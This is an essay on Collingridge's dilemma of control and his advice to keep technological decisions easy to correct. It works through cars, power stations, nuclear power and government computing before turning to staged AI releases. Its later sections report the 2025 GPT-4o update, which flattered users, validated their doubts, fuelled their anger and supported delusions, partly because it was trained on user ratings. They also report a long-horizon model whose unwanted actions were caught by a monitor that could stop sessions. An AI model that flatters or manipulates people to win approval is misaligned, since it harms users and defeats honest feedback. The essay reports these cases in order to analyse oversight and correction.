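# Collingridge's remedy: keeping decisions about technology easy to correct

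## The control dilemma and Collingridge's rule for choosing

David Collingridge was a British scholar of science and technology policy, active from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. His best-known book, *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is about how a society can keep the power to change its technologies when it cannot predict their effects. This difficulty is now called the Collingridge dilemma, though he called it the dilemma of control. Writers on "responsible innovation", who want researchers and firms to think about social effects while a technology is still taking shape, cite the dilemma constantly. Genus and Stirling (2018) point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that these writers engage much less with the rest of his argument. The rest includes his remedy, which was to stop relying on forecasts and choose options whose mistakes people can find early and correct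 easily.

Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harm exists or is coming, and they must be able to change the technology to escape it. Often only one of these conditions holds at a time. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its social effects to justify changing it. Collingridge wrote in his 1980 book that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy (1996), *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

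### The motor car in 1908

His example was the car. In 1908, the year Ford brought out the Model T, makers and governments could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but they could not have foreseen the polluted air, the lead in petrol, the drain on a non-renewable fuel or the changes in how people lived. By the time Collingridge wrote, those harms were well known, but towns, industries and habits had grown up around the car, which he called entrenchment. He named the situation of 1908 the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the later situation the "control horn".

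People in the 1900s did complain about cars. In May 1906 the MP for Knutsford asked the minister for local government about farmers in Cheshire and elsewhere who suffered from the dust that cars threw up on dry country roads. The minister, John Burns, answered that local bodies were still sending him resolutions about this "vexatious and damaging nuisance" and that he was forwarding them to a Royal Commission, according to Hansard (1906), the record of Parliament's debates. This scrutiny dealt with a harm that anyone standing by the road could see. Refiners did not start adding lead to petrol until the 1920s, so no inquiry in 1906 could have found the people it hurt.

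Collingridge never set out the dilemma as a formal argument, so Croy did. In Croy's version, one either tries to control a technology by predicting its consequences, and fails because the predictions are unreliable, or reacts as the consequences unfold, and fails because the technology has become rigid. This strict version leaves out everything in between. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, remark that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late", and Croy asks whether the electric car of 1990 was a new technology in the sense that the car of 1908 was. Much about the electric car was surely predictable.

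The record of regulation is also evidence against the starkest reading of the dilemma. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which reviews some forty years of environmental and safety policy, argues that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine or factory still emits gases that chemists understand, and regulators can work out where those gases will go without understanding much about the machine. Regulators usually brought such harms under control late, as with pollution from cars already on the road, but they did control them. They had more trouble when the harm came about in a new way, when it depended on how people and institutions responded to the technology, or when the technology was a diffuse capability that nobody could define well. The dilemma's problem of prediction is most severe in these cases.

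### Why he gave up on better forecasts

Collingridge thought that most attempts to escape the dilemma had tried to improve forecasts, and he expected them all to fail. In a passage that Liebert and Schmidt quote, he wrote that "the future development of the technology cannot be foreseen in any detail" because it depends on too many unknown factors.

His main target was Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of rational choice when the outcome is uncertain. A Bayesian lists the possible states of the world, gives each state *s* a probability *p(s)*, gives each available act *a* a value *u(a, s)* in each state, and picks the act with the highest expected value:

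EV(*a*) = Σ *p(s)* × *u(a, s)*, summed over all the states on the list.

This procedure can be used even when evidence is thin, because the probabilities can be personal degrees of belief, and someone who knows little can spread them widely over the possible states. Collingridge saw a problem in the earlier step of listing those states. If the state that turns out to matter is not on the list, it cannot be given a probability. A planner in 1908 might have listed dust, noise and frightened horses, but would not have listed leaded petrol.

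In *Judgment and decision making with unknown states and outcomes*, Smithson uses "sample space" to mean all the starting points, alternatives and outcomes, and recalls the usual contrast between risk, where every outcome has a probability, and uncertainty. Collingridge described a case worse than either, in which part of the sample space is missing, and called it a decision under ignorance.

A Bayesian can reply by adding one more column, headed "something else", and giving it a probability. But the column also needs a value, and it is hard to see where that would come from. Experience with earlier technologies might supply a rough one. Collingridge did think that people could learn from earlier technologies, but he wanted to learn which kinds of decision tend to end in big mistakes. Genus and Stirling read him as saying that people can know about a class of similar decisions even when they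 lack knowledge about the technology in hand.

Collingridge's complaint about lists reflects a more general view, which he took from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that inferences from observations to theories are invalid and that science can do without them. He thought scientists make progress by proposing theories that could turn out false and then trying to refute them. In his doctoral thesis, *The fallibilist theory of value and its application to decision making* (1979), Collingridge applied this view to values and decisions. Justifying a decision requires a value judgement, and justifying that judgement requires another. The regress stops only at a fundamental value that needs no support, and he argued that no such values exist. Nearly all value judgements also have factual consequences, so a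 new fact can always upset them.

On this view a decision is rational if the people making it expose it to criticism, whether or not it maximises anything. Since any decision may prove wrong, the thesis already favours decisions that are easy to reverse.

David Sanford Horner applies Collingridge's argument to large computer systems. He describes the opposing view as the claim that a decision is rational to the extent that the people making it can justify it. He argues that decisions about something like a national air traffic control system cannot meet that standard, because full information is only ever about the past. Genus and Stirling add that when only fully justified decisions count as rational, officials and experts come under strong political pressure to play down what they do not know.

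One can accept Collingridge's rule without accepting all of this. Popper's philosophy gives a reason to expect mistakes but no reason to expect large ones, and a Bayesian would also give up something for the freedom to change course. Popperians and Bayesians disagree about how anyone could work out what that freedom is worth.

### What makes a decision easy to correct

If error is unavoidable, decision-makers should consider what happens when a choice turns out to be wrong. Collingridge calls a choice that is easy to correct "corrigible". (In AI safety, the word usually describes a system that accepts correction from the people responsible for it; here it describes a decision.) In the definition that Croy quotes, a decision is highly corrigible when "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply", and when the harm it does in the meantime is small and people can end it quickly and at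 little expense.

That definition involves four ideas. Monitoring is the continued "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error". Croy thinks it may be the most important idea in Collingridge, and distinguishes it from ordinary evaluation. Someone evaluating a teaching program asks whether pupils learn more with it. Someone monitoring the decision to adopt the program also watches for effects it was not bought to produce, such as changes in attitudes, behaviour and relations in the classroom. Error cost is the loss that a mistaken decision causes until someone corrects it. Control cost is the cost of applying the remedy. Response time is the time people need to discover the mistake and make the remedy effective.

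A rough sum shows how these fit together. Suppose that a mistake does *e* pounds' worth of damage a year and that the response time is *T* years. The error cost is then *e* × *T*, and the whole bill for having been wrong is about

monitoring cost + (*e* × *T*) + control cost.

A cheap remedy is worth little if people take twenty years to notice the damage, and noticing it at once helps little if the remedy takes that long. Both horns of the dilemma appear in this sum. In 1908 the control cost for the car was low, but *T* was enormous because discovery took decades. By 1980 discovery took no time, but the control cost had become huge.

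Collingridge held that his rule could take three equivalent forms. One can make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, or, as he put it, "keep your future options open". One can see why he equated them, since someone who can easily switch to another option can correct a mistake by switching, and mistakes stay small in a system that responds quickly to its controller.

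The version about systems is the most useful, because it shows how someone could follow the rule without knowing the consequences. In *Critical Decision Making* (1982), in a passage that Croy quotes at length, Collingridge imagines a controller steering a system through its surroundings. The controller receives signals about how the system is doing and adjusts it, and each adjustment takes time to work. The controller cannot predict the pay-offs, and so cannot use them to choose between two systems, but can know how each system is built. Collingridge concludes that flexibility is "to be judged from the system itself". A captain who doesn't know where the rocks are can still tell which of two ships turns faster. In the same way, a buyer who doesn't know what harm a plant will do can still find out how long it takes to build, how big its units are and how much money must be spent before it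 produces anything.

Being easy to correct and being easy to control are not quite as equivalent as Collingridge made them sound. For Genus and Stirling, controllability covers fixing particular errors, but also how well, how cheaply and how soon people outside the industry can change the direction of a technology's development. If a firm could fix any fault in its product within a week but nobody outside the firm had any say in the product's direction, the technology would still be hard to control, even though each decision was easy to correct.

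Collingridge added two pieces of advice for particular situations. One is to favour technologies that are insensitive to error. Genus and Stirling take this to mean a short response time and a small gap between the mistaken choice and the right one, so that the losses from a mistake "make little difference to the final pay-off".

The other rule applies when nobody knows what the control cost will be, as is usual early on. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have estimated the cost of cleaning exhaust gases. In such cases he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, because a correction may well mean writing off the original investment, and people know the size of that investment at the start.

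Smithson gives similar advice for situations in which people cannot list the possible outcomes. The advice is to expect more surprises than intuition suggests, keep enough options open, and look for outcomes that people can steer and observe and that do not bring sunk costs or an expensive transition.

Collingridge acknowledged, in the passage where he set out the three forms, that high flexibility is generally expensive. Monitoring requires staff and instruments, keeping a second design alive means paying for something that may never be used, and using small units means losing economies of scale. He also wrote of paying for corrigibility with "high control costs", which is odd given his definition of control cost. He seems to mean the cost of staying able to correct a decision, not the cost of any one correction.

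### Neither a ban nor a wait

The rule is not a recommendation to ban technologies early. An early ban requires knowledge of harms that people lack while a technology is new. In 1908, supporters of a ban would have had to argue from harms that nobody could name. A ban may also be mistaken, and its effects are hard to monitor because the lost benefits of a technology people never had are harder to see than the damage done by one in use.

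Liebert and Schmidt worry, in a note, that taking Collingridge's criteria seriously might stop the development of new technologies. The worry is partly justified. Genus and Stirling report that by 1983 Collingridge was writing that people ought to avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally, that is, in small steps they adjust as results and objections come in. For a technology that comes only in one vast, irreversible piece, the rule does amount to a refusal. But most technologies come in more than one size and design, and people can introduce them at more than one speed. In those cases, people can use the rule to rank the options without rejecting the technology itself.

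Waiting to see what happens is also a mistake. It takes no effort at first, but it relies entirely on controlling the technology later, when that has become hard. Under Collingridge's rule, people do most of the work before any harm appears, by choosing the small version over the large one, setting up monitoring and paying to keep a rival technology available. In 1908 that might have meant keeping electric cars, steam cars and trams in business alongside petrol cars. Nobody would have needed to foresee smog or lead poisoning to do this, and a country that had done it would have had alternatives when those problems came.

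### A power station, with invented figures

Electricity supply illustrates the rule well because unit size matters so much there. A system of many small units leaves far wider options open than one of a few very large units, as Genus and Stirling put Collingridge's view, but it gives up economies of scale. All the figures that follow are invented.

Forecasters expect demand to grow by 1,200 megawatts (MW). The electricity company can build one large station, which takes ten years and costs £1,200m, or up to twelve units of 100 MW, which each take two years and cost £120m. It would start each small unit only when demand for it appears. The small units cost 20 per cent more per megawatt.

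| Actual growth in demand | Large station | Small units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 MW | £1,200m | £1,440m | small units cost £240m more |
| 1,000 MW | £1,200m | £1,200m | none |
| 600 MW | £1,200m | £720m | small units save £480m |
| 300 MW | £1,200m | £360m | small units save £840m |
| none | £1,200m | £0 | small units save £1,200m |

If the forecast is right, the large station costs £240m less than twelve small units. If demand grows by only 300 MW, the company needs just three small units and saves £840m by choosing them over the large station. The two plans break even at 1,000 MW, so the large station is cheaper only if demand growth falls short of the forecast by less than a sixth.

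 Put more simply, the large station is the cheaper plan only if demand passes five-sixths of what the forecasters expected.

The saving of £840m slightly overstates the advantage of the small units, because each takes two years to build and the company has to start before the demand has fully arrived. If demand had been climbing steadily towards 1,200 MW over ten years and then stopped growing, two or three units would have been under construction, and the company would have spent up to £360m on plant that nobody needed. Even if it had wasted the full £360m, it would be £480m better off than with the large station.

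The company could cancel the large station partway through, but this would still cost more than starting small. Suppose it spends the £1,200m evenly over the ten years and sees after four that demand will grow by only 300 MW. It has then spent £480m on a station that will never produce power, and must still spend £360m on three small units, for a total of £840m. That is less than the cost of finishing the large station, but £480m more than starting small would have cost. The company discovers its mistake at the same time under either plan, but the large station requires it to commit more money before then.

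The example leaves out fuel, running costs and interest. Including interest would usually favour the small units, because a pound spent later costs less in today's terms. This time value of money counters economies of scale, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Drivers of Flexibility* (2021) describes as the main economic argument for building big and early.

A Bayesian who was certain that demand would grow by either 1,200 MW or 300 MW would choose the small units if the chance of the lower figure was above 240 ÷ (240 + 840), or about 22 per cent. Collingridge would have rejected this calculation because demand may change in a way nobody has considered. He would have compared the possible losses instead. A company that builds small knows before it starts that it can overpay by at most £240m, whereas one that builds large could waste the whole £1,200m. The small units therefore look like cheap insurance,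 although Croy doubts that anyone can call insurance cheap without some idea of how likely the loss is.

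## Why some technologies are hard to correct

Whether the benefits of Collingridge's remedy outweigh its drawbacks depends on how hard it is to correct a mistake without it. He thought it was usually very hard, as much because of forecasts, rivalry and expertise as because of machinery.

### How mistakes survive

The best known of these reasons is entrenchment, and leaded petrol is a simple example. Once refiners sold leaded fuel, carmakers could design engines with higher compression, which ran badly on unleaded petrol. By the time governments wanted to remove the lead, they had to change engines and refineries as well as the additive. Entrenchment therefore raises the control cost and lengthens the response time. Genus and Stirling stress that the problem is a lack of power as well as a lack of information. Collingridge still wanted people to keep monitoring entrenched technologies, because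 any judgement about them is provisional.

Collingridge found another obstacle in energy planning, which he called the "hedging circle". Planners who fear power cuts assume generous growth in demand. They think of error as a failure to meet that demand, so building more of the usual large power stations looks safer than building small local plants or saving energy. Once the stations open, consumers use more energy because supply is plentiful, and demand rises to meet the forecast.

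Suppose the invented electricity company builds the 1,200 MW station when demand would otherwise have grown by only 300 MW. It then has 900 MW to spare and a strong incentive to sell it cheaply. If households respond by installing electric heating and demand grows by 1,200 MW, the large station will seem to have been £240m cheaper than the small units. Nobody will discover the mistake, because the spare capacity that would have revealed it is in use.

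For two decades, generous forecasts of electricity demand seemed to come true for American utilities. US generating capacity grew from 102,000 MW in 1955 to 480,000 MW in 1975, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, and the growth in demand encouraged executives to order coal and nuclear plants of unprecedented size. But energy use stopped rising in step with the economy after the oil shock of 1973, which left utilities building plants to meet demand that never materialized.

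Competition can also make a mistake harder to correct, even though rivals usually produce variety. Collingridge argued that firms or countries with the same picture of the future compete to reach it first. If every carmaker expects petrol to win, they will all spend their money on better petrol engines, and none will keep developing a steam car in case petrol proves harmful. They also have little reason to look hard for faults in the technology they are racing to perfect.

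Collingridge thought that experts could not be relied on to find those faults, because they tended to be too optimistic and too narrowly technical, and served the large organisations that commissioned their work. One of his examples was Robert Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s. Kehoe's findings came to determine what level of exposure counted as safe, and that level was wrong. When one person dominates a field, few others are in a position to notice such an error. Collingridge did not want scientists to be neutral, and saw "nothing wrong" in their acting as advocates. He objected to unequal funding, the dominance of a few authorities and official secrecy, all of which protect one side's experts from criticism.

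### Four signs of inflexibility

In *The Management of Scale* (1992) Collingridge used four signs of an inflexible technology: a long lead time, large units, high capital cost and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A long lead time delays the first evidence of a mistake. If the units are large there are few of them, so builders learn little from one before committing to the next. High capital cost puts money at risk before the technology has produced anything, and specialised infrastructure may be worthless if the technology fails.

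Collingridge applied the signs to projects that had little else in common. In the 1960s, British councils put up tower blocks from factory-made panels, a method that was profitable only with large orders. They had built many by 1968, when a gas explosion brought down one corner of Ronan Point in London. Large irrigation schemes in developing countries need dams and main canals before any farmer gets water, so planners learn late whether farmers can use it. NASA meant the space shuttle to replace most other American launchers, and when *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the fleet stayed on the ground for more than two and a half years.

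Collingridge chose these projects after they had already disappointed people, so they are weak evidence of how often inflexible technologies fail, though better evidence of how much a failure costs.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power has all four signs. A nuclear station takes years to build, comes as a very large unit, costs a great deal before it sells any electricity and depends on a separate industry to enrich its uranium. Collingridge devoted *Technology in the Policy Process* (1983) to the history of nuclear power in Britain, the United States and France. He concluded that mistakes in introducing it would be very costly and hard to put right. He thought the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns, was even less flexible, and wanted research on it to stop.

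American utilities increased the size of their reactors faster than they could learn from them. Reactors grew about fivefold in the 1960s, yet by 1970 complete cost figures existed for only five plants of more than 500 MW, and nobody published a statistical analysis of nuclear costs until 1974. The cover of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984) showed a reactor in Washington State that was 60 per cent complete. Its owners had invested $2.1bn in it and then postponed finishing it. Other American plants did well, but their success could not recover that money.

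In Britain the mistake took longer to become clear. In *Britain's 'great leap forward' was start of nuclear power failure*, Kay calls the economics hopeless even after the owners had written the capital costs down to almost zero. New gas-fired plants had made electricity cheaper, and British Energy, which ran the nuclear stations, collapsed in 2002. The planners who ordered the early stations can hardly have considered the possibility of such gas plants.

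The long lead time is only partly a matter of physics. According to Works in Progress' *Why British nuclear flopped*, Britain's early stations regularly took less than five years to build, while Hinkley Point C, now under construction in Somerset, will have taken at least 13 years and gone £17bn over budget. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) reports that lead times rose over the years in Western countries but stayed fairly short and steady in East Asia, and attributes part of the difference to the capacity and autonomy of regional and local governments. Collingridge held that a buyer could judge flexibility from the system itself, but a buyer who looked only at the reactor would have missed much of what makes it slow to build.

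Reactors also had a reputation in the 1970s as a danger that nobody could manage. Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, replies that their safety record has been remarkably successful. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Projected radiation deaths from Fukushima in 2011 also round to zero, although the evacuation killed about fifty ill and elderly people. Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon after the accident in 1986, and Parson gives a projection of about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Three accidents like Chernobyl every year would still kill fewer people than coal-fired power in the United States, to which he attributes 13,200 deaths in 2010.

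Parson agrees with Collingridge that people could not reliably calculate the risks of nuclear power. Engineers compensated by adding several layers of safeguards, so that a single failure would not cause a catastrophe. There were few plants, competent organisations ran them, and lessons from minor failures spread easily. Hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle. Parson adds that a few decades may be too short a record for judging such rare disasters, and that precautions for handling nuclear waste and against diverting material to weapons are weaker.

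Parson's evidence on reactor accidents is strong, but a station can also be a mistake because it costs too much or nobody needs it. Operators get warning of major faults from minor ones, whereas owners may get no warning that a station is unneeded until most of the money has been spent. The safeguards may have added to this problem, because owners must pay for most of them before the station earns anything, and Parson allows that some may be excessively costly. *Entrapment in large technology systems* (2000), which examines institutional commitments to nuclear technology, concludes that policy should give far more attention to keeping infrastructure reversible and adaptable.

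### Computerising social security

Programmers can rewrite software without demolishing anything, so computing looks much more flexible than nuclear power. In *Can Government Information-Systems Be Inflexible Technology*, Collingridge and Margetts (1994) tested that impression on the Operational Strategy, the programme to computerise the UK's social security system. In 1983–84 the social security system employed about 106,000 people and cost some £1.5bn to administer (Hansard, 1984). Of the four departments the National Audit Office examined in 1984, only the Department of Health and Social Security (DHSS) had begun full strategic planning of its computing with strong involvement from senior managers.

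The department's 1982 plan put the cost at £720m and the net savings at £1,160m over twenty years. Hansard (1989) restates these figures at 1987–88 prices as £856m and £1,379m. By 1988 the estimated cost had reached £1,200m at the same prices, ministers told MPs in Hansard. Hansard (1990) gives a cost of about £1,800m, and Hansard (1993) gives £2,640m, by which time the department had spent £1,550m.

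The yearly costs of the DSS computer projects in Hansard (1991), at 1988–89 prices, add up to £1,755m for the years to 1999, which suggests that the real cost roughly doubled. Some of the increase paid for work outside the original plan. Kelsey (1994), in *2.6bn pounds DSS computer 'failure'*, reported that the cost had risen to almost four times the original estimate, but this overstates the overrun because some of the rise was inflation and the projects had changed a good deal since 1982.

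The yearly figures also show how much money the department had to commit before it broke even. By March 1992, ten years after the plan, cumulative costs would exceed savings by £574m, and the department would not break even until 1995–96. The savings were also uncertain. The 1991 figures put them at £444m for the four years to 1991–92, but Hansard (1993) gives about £124m for the same period, though the two figures may not count the same things.

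Estimates of the jobs that computers would save rose and fell. In 1982 the department expected to save about 25,000 posts. The figure was around 16,000 in Hansard (1987) and 21,000 in the department's 1989 annual review. In Hansard's *Remote benefit assessment*, a minister put the saving at 12,250 by 1995. She explained that such estimates came from the theoretical timings of the new systems, and that staff could do the research only once the systems were fully operational. The long lead time had delayed the discovery of error, much as Collingridge said it would.

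The programme had some successes. Ministers brought its completion forward by nine months (Hansard, 1988), and the department finished the first stage in July 1991 (Hansard, 1992). By 1991–92 a retirement pension claim took 15.8 days to clear, down from 24.7 under the clerical system. A spokeswoman told Kelsey that the project had saved taxpayers more than £3bn, but could not give details.

Collingridge and Margetts argued that large government computing projects can meet the criteria for inflexible technology even if the computers work. They also argued that computing is not inherently inflexible and that more flexible alternatives are always available, and gave examples from private firms and public bodies.

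The department also had a small, flexible system. While the mainframe programme was under way, local offices used microcomputers to help run the social fund, a new scheme of loans and grants that began in 1988. The early software was unreliable and offices complained, but within months the department had found the faults and removed many of them in a new release that July. The microcomputer systems cost £27m in all, which is not comparable with the cost of the mainframes because the mainframes would do far more. The UK Government's *UK GOV ICT Strategy* later created a presumption against any computing project worth more than £100m over its lifetime.

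### Sharing the power to block

Better criteria will not help much if the people making the decision prefer inflexible technology. Governments ordered nuclear stations knowing that they were large and expensive. The stations suited central control and offered lasting work to the experts and administrators who ran them. Collingridge's remedy therefore also had a political part, which he based on the work of the American political scientist Charles Lindblom.

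Lindblom argued in 1959 that governments do better to make small changes to existing policy than to plan comprehensively. People with a stake in the outcome, whom he called partisans, press their own interests and keep adjusting to one another, which prevents some of the worst mistakes of central planning. Small steps can still add up to a large change. This approach is called incrementalism. It becomes "intelligent trial and error" when people design the steps so that errors show up early and do little damage.

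Collingridge's study of nuclear power convinced him that Lindblom's method could not work for a technology that can't be developed in small steps, so he advised avoiding such technologies. He also wanted power spread widely enough to keep the steps small. In 1992 he wrote that learning by trial and error "requires mutual co-ordination between disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". Promoters who need everyone's consent have to propose something whose failure the others could tolerate. Genus and Stirling add that, on this approach, governments should not prop up favoured technologies with subsidies and tax allowances.

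Vetoes can conflict with Collingridge's rule, because the owners of an entrenched technology can use them to stop others from correcting it. Shared power may also slow construction. If local autonomy helps to explain why Western reactors take so long to build, giving more groups a veto will lengthen lead times, and Collingridge counts long lead times as a sign of inflexibility. He could reply that a project that cannot win consent in good time should not go ahead, but that is a much weaker reply when the project is meant to replace something harmful.

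In 1984 Johnston criticised Collingridge for treating technology as separate from the society that tries to control it. Collingridge replied in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". His account of the hedging circle supports this reply, since it is about planners and consumers as much as power stations. His four signs are more open to Johnston's criticism. They look like properties of the equipment, but the history of nuclear lead times suggests that institutions help to produce them.

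Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say. Genus and Stirling make the more practical complaint that he never explained how to identify these people in advance, involve them, or give them real influence over more powerful people. They add that later writers have not solved this problem either.

In the social security case, managers cut off staff participation and brought in consultants, according to the independent report that Kelsey described. Mason's *Computerising* (1987) traces a seven-month strike at the DHSS centre in Newcastle, which cost more than £150m, partly to poor planning for new technology. Staff could strike, but people claiming benefits, who depended on the same system, could not. Collingridge did not say how claimants would have obtained a veto.

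## Releasing AI in small, reversible steps

Computing projects can become as hard to correct as power stations, but Collingridge and Margetts held that more flexible versions are always available. In 1996 Croy tried to work out what a more flexible AI system would be by applying Collingridge's idea of corrigibility to teaching software.

Croy compared two kinds of program. An expert system makes a decision that a teacher used to make, such as how good a student's work is. A decision support system gives the teacher information and analysis but leaves the decision to the teacher. Developers had good reasons to want expert systems. In research that Croy describes, students with their own tutor scored two standard deviations higher than students in classes of thirty, but few schools could afford a human tutor for each student. By 1989 two developers had built an expert system that eventually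 replaced the graduate assistants who evaluated students' work.

Croy thought decision support systems were easier to correct than expert systems. Students and classrooms vary unpredictably, and a teacher can adapt to a new situation, sometimes after seeing a single case. The programs of the time could repeat a lesson for any number of students but adapted badly. He added that this comparison would hold only until computers rivalled people in judgement and learning, and today's models have weakened it considerably. A second reason for his preference has held up better. If a decision support system turns out to be bad, the school can switch it off and the teacher carries on. If an expert system has replaced the assistants, the department must hire and train new ones before it can switch the system off, so the control cost is higher.

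Croy wanted schools to adopt the new software, but slowly, so that they would make fewer mistakes in a given period and have longer to react to each. They would decide what to monitor based on what they valued in education, such as privacy, cooperation and equal opportunity.

### OpenAI's argument for gradual deployment

Companies that release AI in stages now follow a similar practice, usually without citing Collingridge. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls this practice "iterative deployment" and has defended it most fully in three documents from 2025 and 2026, none of which mentions him.

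OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, says the company now believes that AI progress is continuous. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, people can learn from using today's system how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The document attributes OpenAI's initial decision to hold back its GPT-2 model in 2019 to an earlier view, that progress would come in one sudden jump. In that case, developers could only practise for the jump on weaker systems, and it would make sense to treat those systems with more caution than they seemed to need.

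Real use also reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes this point in terms close to Collingridge's: "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It describes a model built to work alone for long periods. When a limited group inside the company used the model under monitoring, it behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that could stop a session. When the company replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

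Each part of this procedure lowers a different term in the cost of a mistake. When only a few people have access, a fault does less damage per day. Monitoring shortens the response time, and the ability to pause or go back to an older version keeps the control cost low. This is the best argument for applying Collingridge's rule to AI. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, which no carmaker or electricity company could do with its products. (A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, gives up this advantage.)

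In OpenAI's *Our principles*, Altman (2026) also argues that society needs time to understand and integrate each level of capability before the next arrives. People can use that time to prepare defences, for example by repairing widely used software with models that are good at finding security flaws. He says the company will err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax constraints as evidence comes in.

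This part of the argument is less secure because a system becomes entrenched in people's work and habits while they are still learning about it. Gradual release helps only if they discover its faults before they come to depend on it.

Small steps also make a release easier to reverse, because the previous version is a close substitute if the new one fails. The standard for taking a step matters too. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, criticised the March 2025 document, according to Fortune (2025). He thought it made the company more inclined to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Collingridge would have objected too, because his rule requires developers to judge, before any evidence of danger exists, how hard a release will be to undo.

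OpenAI has never said that it would release everything. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the company would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits. The March 2025 document mentions giving a risky model only to trusted users, or releasing tools the model has developed instead of the model itself.

OpenAI went further on 30 November 2026, when it called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), who writes about learning technology, quotes its two principles in a piece with the same title. The limits should evolve, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. Downes calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point about the first principle, since a limit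 that evolves can always move up. The second would change the practice more, because developers would have to demonstrate safeguards before passing a threshold, whereas under iterative deployment they learn from each step after taking it.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes in unusual detail the checks the company had run.

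OpenAI had tested the update on sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff had talked with the model. Safety tests had mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do, along with the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A small number of users had tried the update in a comparison with the existing model, and they seemed to like it.

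None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no measurement of this to weigh against the good results and launched anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked. The update added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. But the company also judged the trial partly by these ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well on them whether or not it was helping. Collingridge described a similar problem in the "hedging circle", where consumers used up the spare electricity that would have revealed the planners' mistake.

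OpenAI found the mistake quickly once everybody had the update. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched early use and feedback over the weekend. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports from users, including some that the model had supported delusions. By Sunday the company knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback ended about five days after the rollout began.

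The control cost was low because OpenAI had kept the previous version and could still run it. Nobody knows the error cost. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare harm could have reached many people. If, say, 300 million people used the update in those five days and one in 100,000 did something rash because of it, that would be 3,000 people. With so many users, a response time of five days is not obviously short, and OpenAI could have reduced the damage more by widening access slowly than by reversing the update faster.

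The company promised to test for flattery before each launch, and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed something odd could not easily tell that the model had changed.

### The model that users wanted back

A little over three months later, OpenAI found GPT-4o much harder to remove. It took the model out of ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others had come to treat it as a friend or confidant. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By its own count, only about one user in a thousand still chose the model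 on a given day. Some of those users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead.

If the mistake was removing GPT-4o suddenly, the episode was a success for corrigibility. Users complained at once, and the company could easily reverse the decision because it still had the model. But anyone who thought GPT-4o encouraged unhealthy attachment would have seen the removal itself as a correction, and the people most attached to the model were the ones who resisted it.

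Both changes were easy to engineer. In April OpenAI had replaced one version of GPT-4o with another that users already knew. In August it removed a model they had relied on, and they bore much of the disruption. The model had been in ChatGPT for only fifteen months. Cars took decades to become so hard to give up, mostly because towns and industries had adjusted to them. With GPT-4o the adjustment was largely personal, so inspecting the software would not have revealed it.

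In its account of the April update, OpenAI had already written that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. It had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work was not part of its pre-launch checks. Monitoring in Collingridge's sense would have included tracking the growth of this reliance, because it makes every later correction harder. A company can also make corrections easier by running the old and new models side by side for a while, as OpenAI ended up doing.

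### Acne prescriptions in Utah

OpenAI chose the steps and decided when to go back in both of these episodes, but in Utah a state government has a part in the decision. In October 2026, Utah allowed a company called Nolla Health to have its AI write first prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

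In Croy's terms, the pilot starts as a decision support system and becomes an expert system once the evidence seems good enough. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. A patient who gets the wrong one can usually stop using it, so most mistakes should do little harm.

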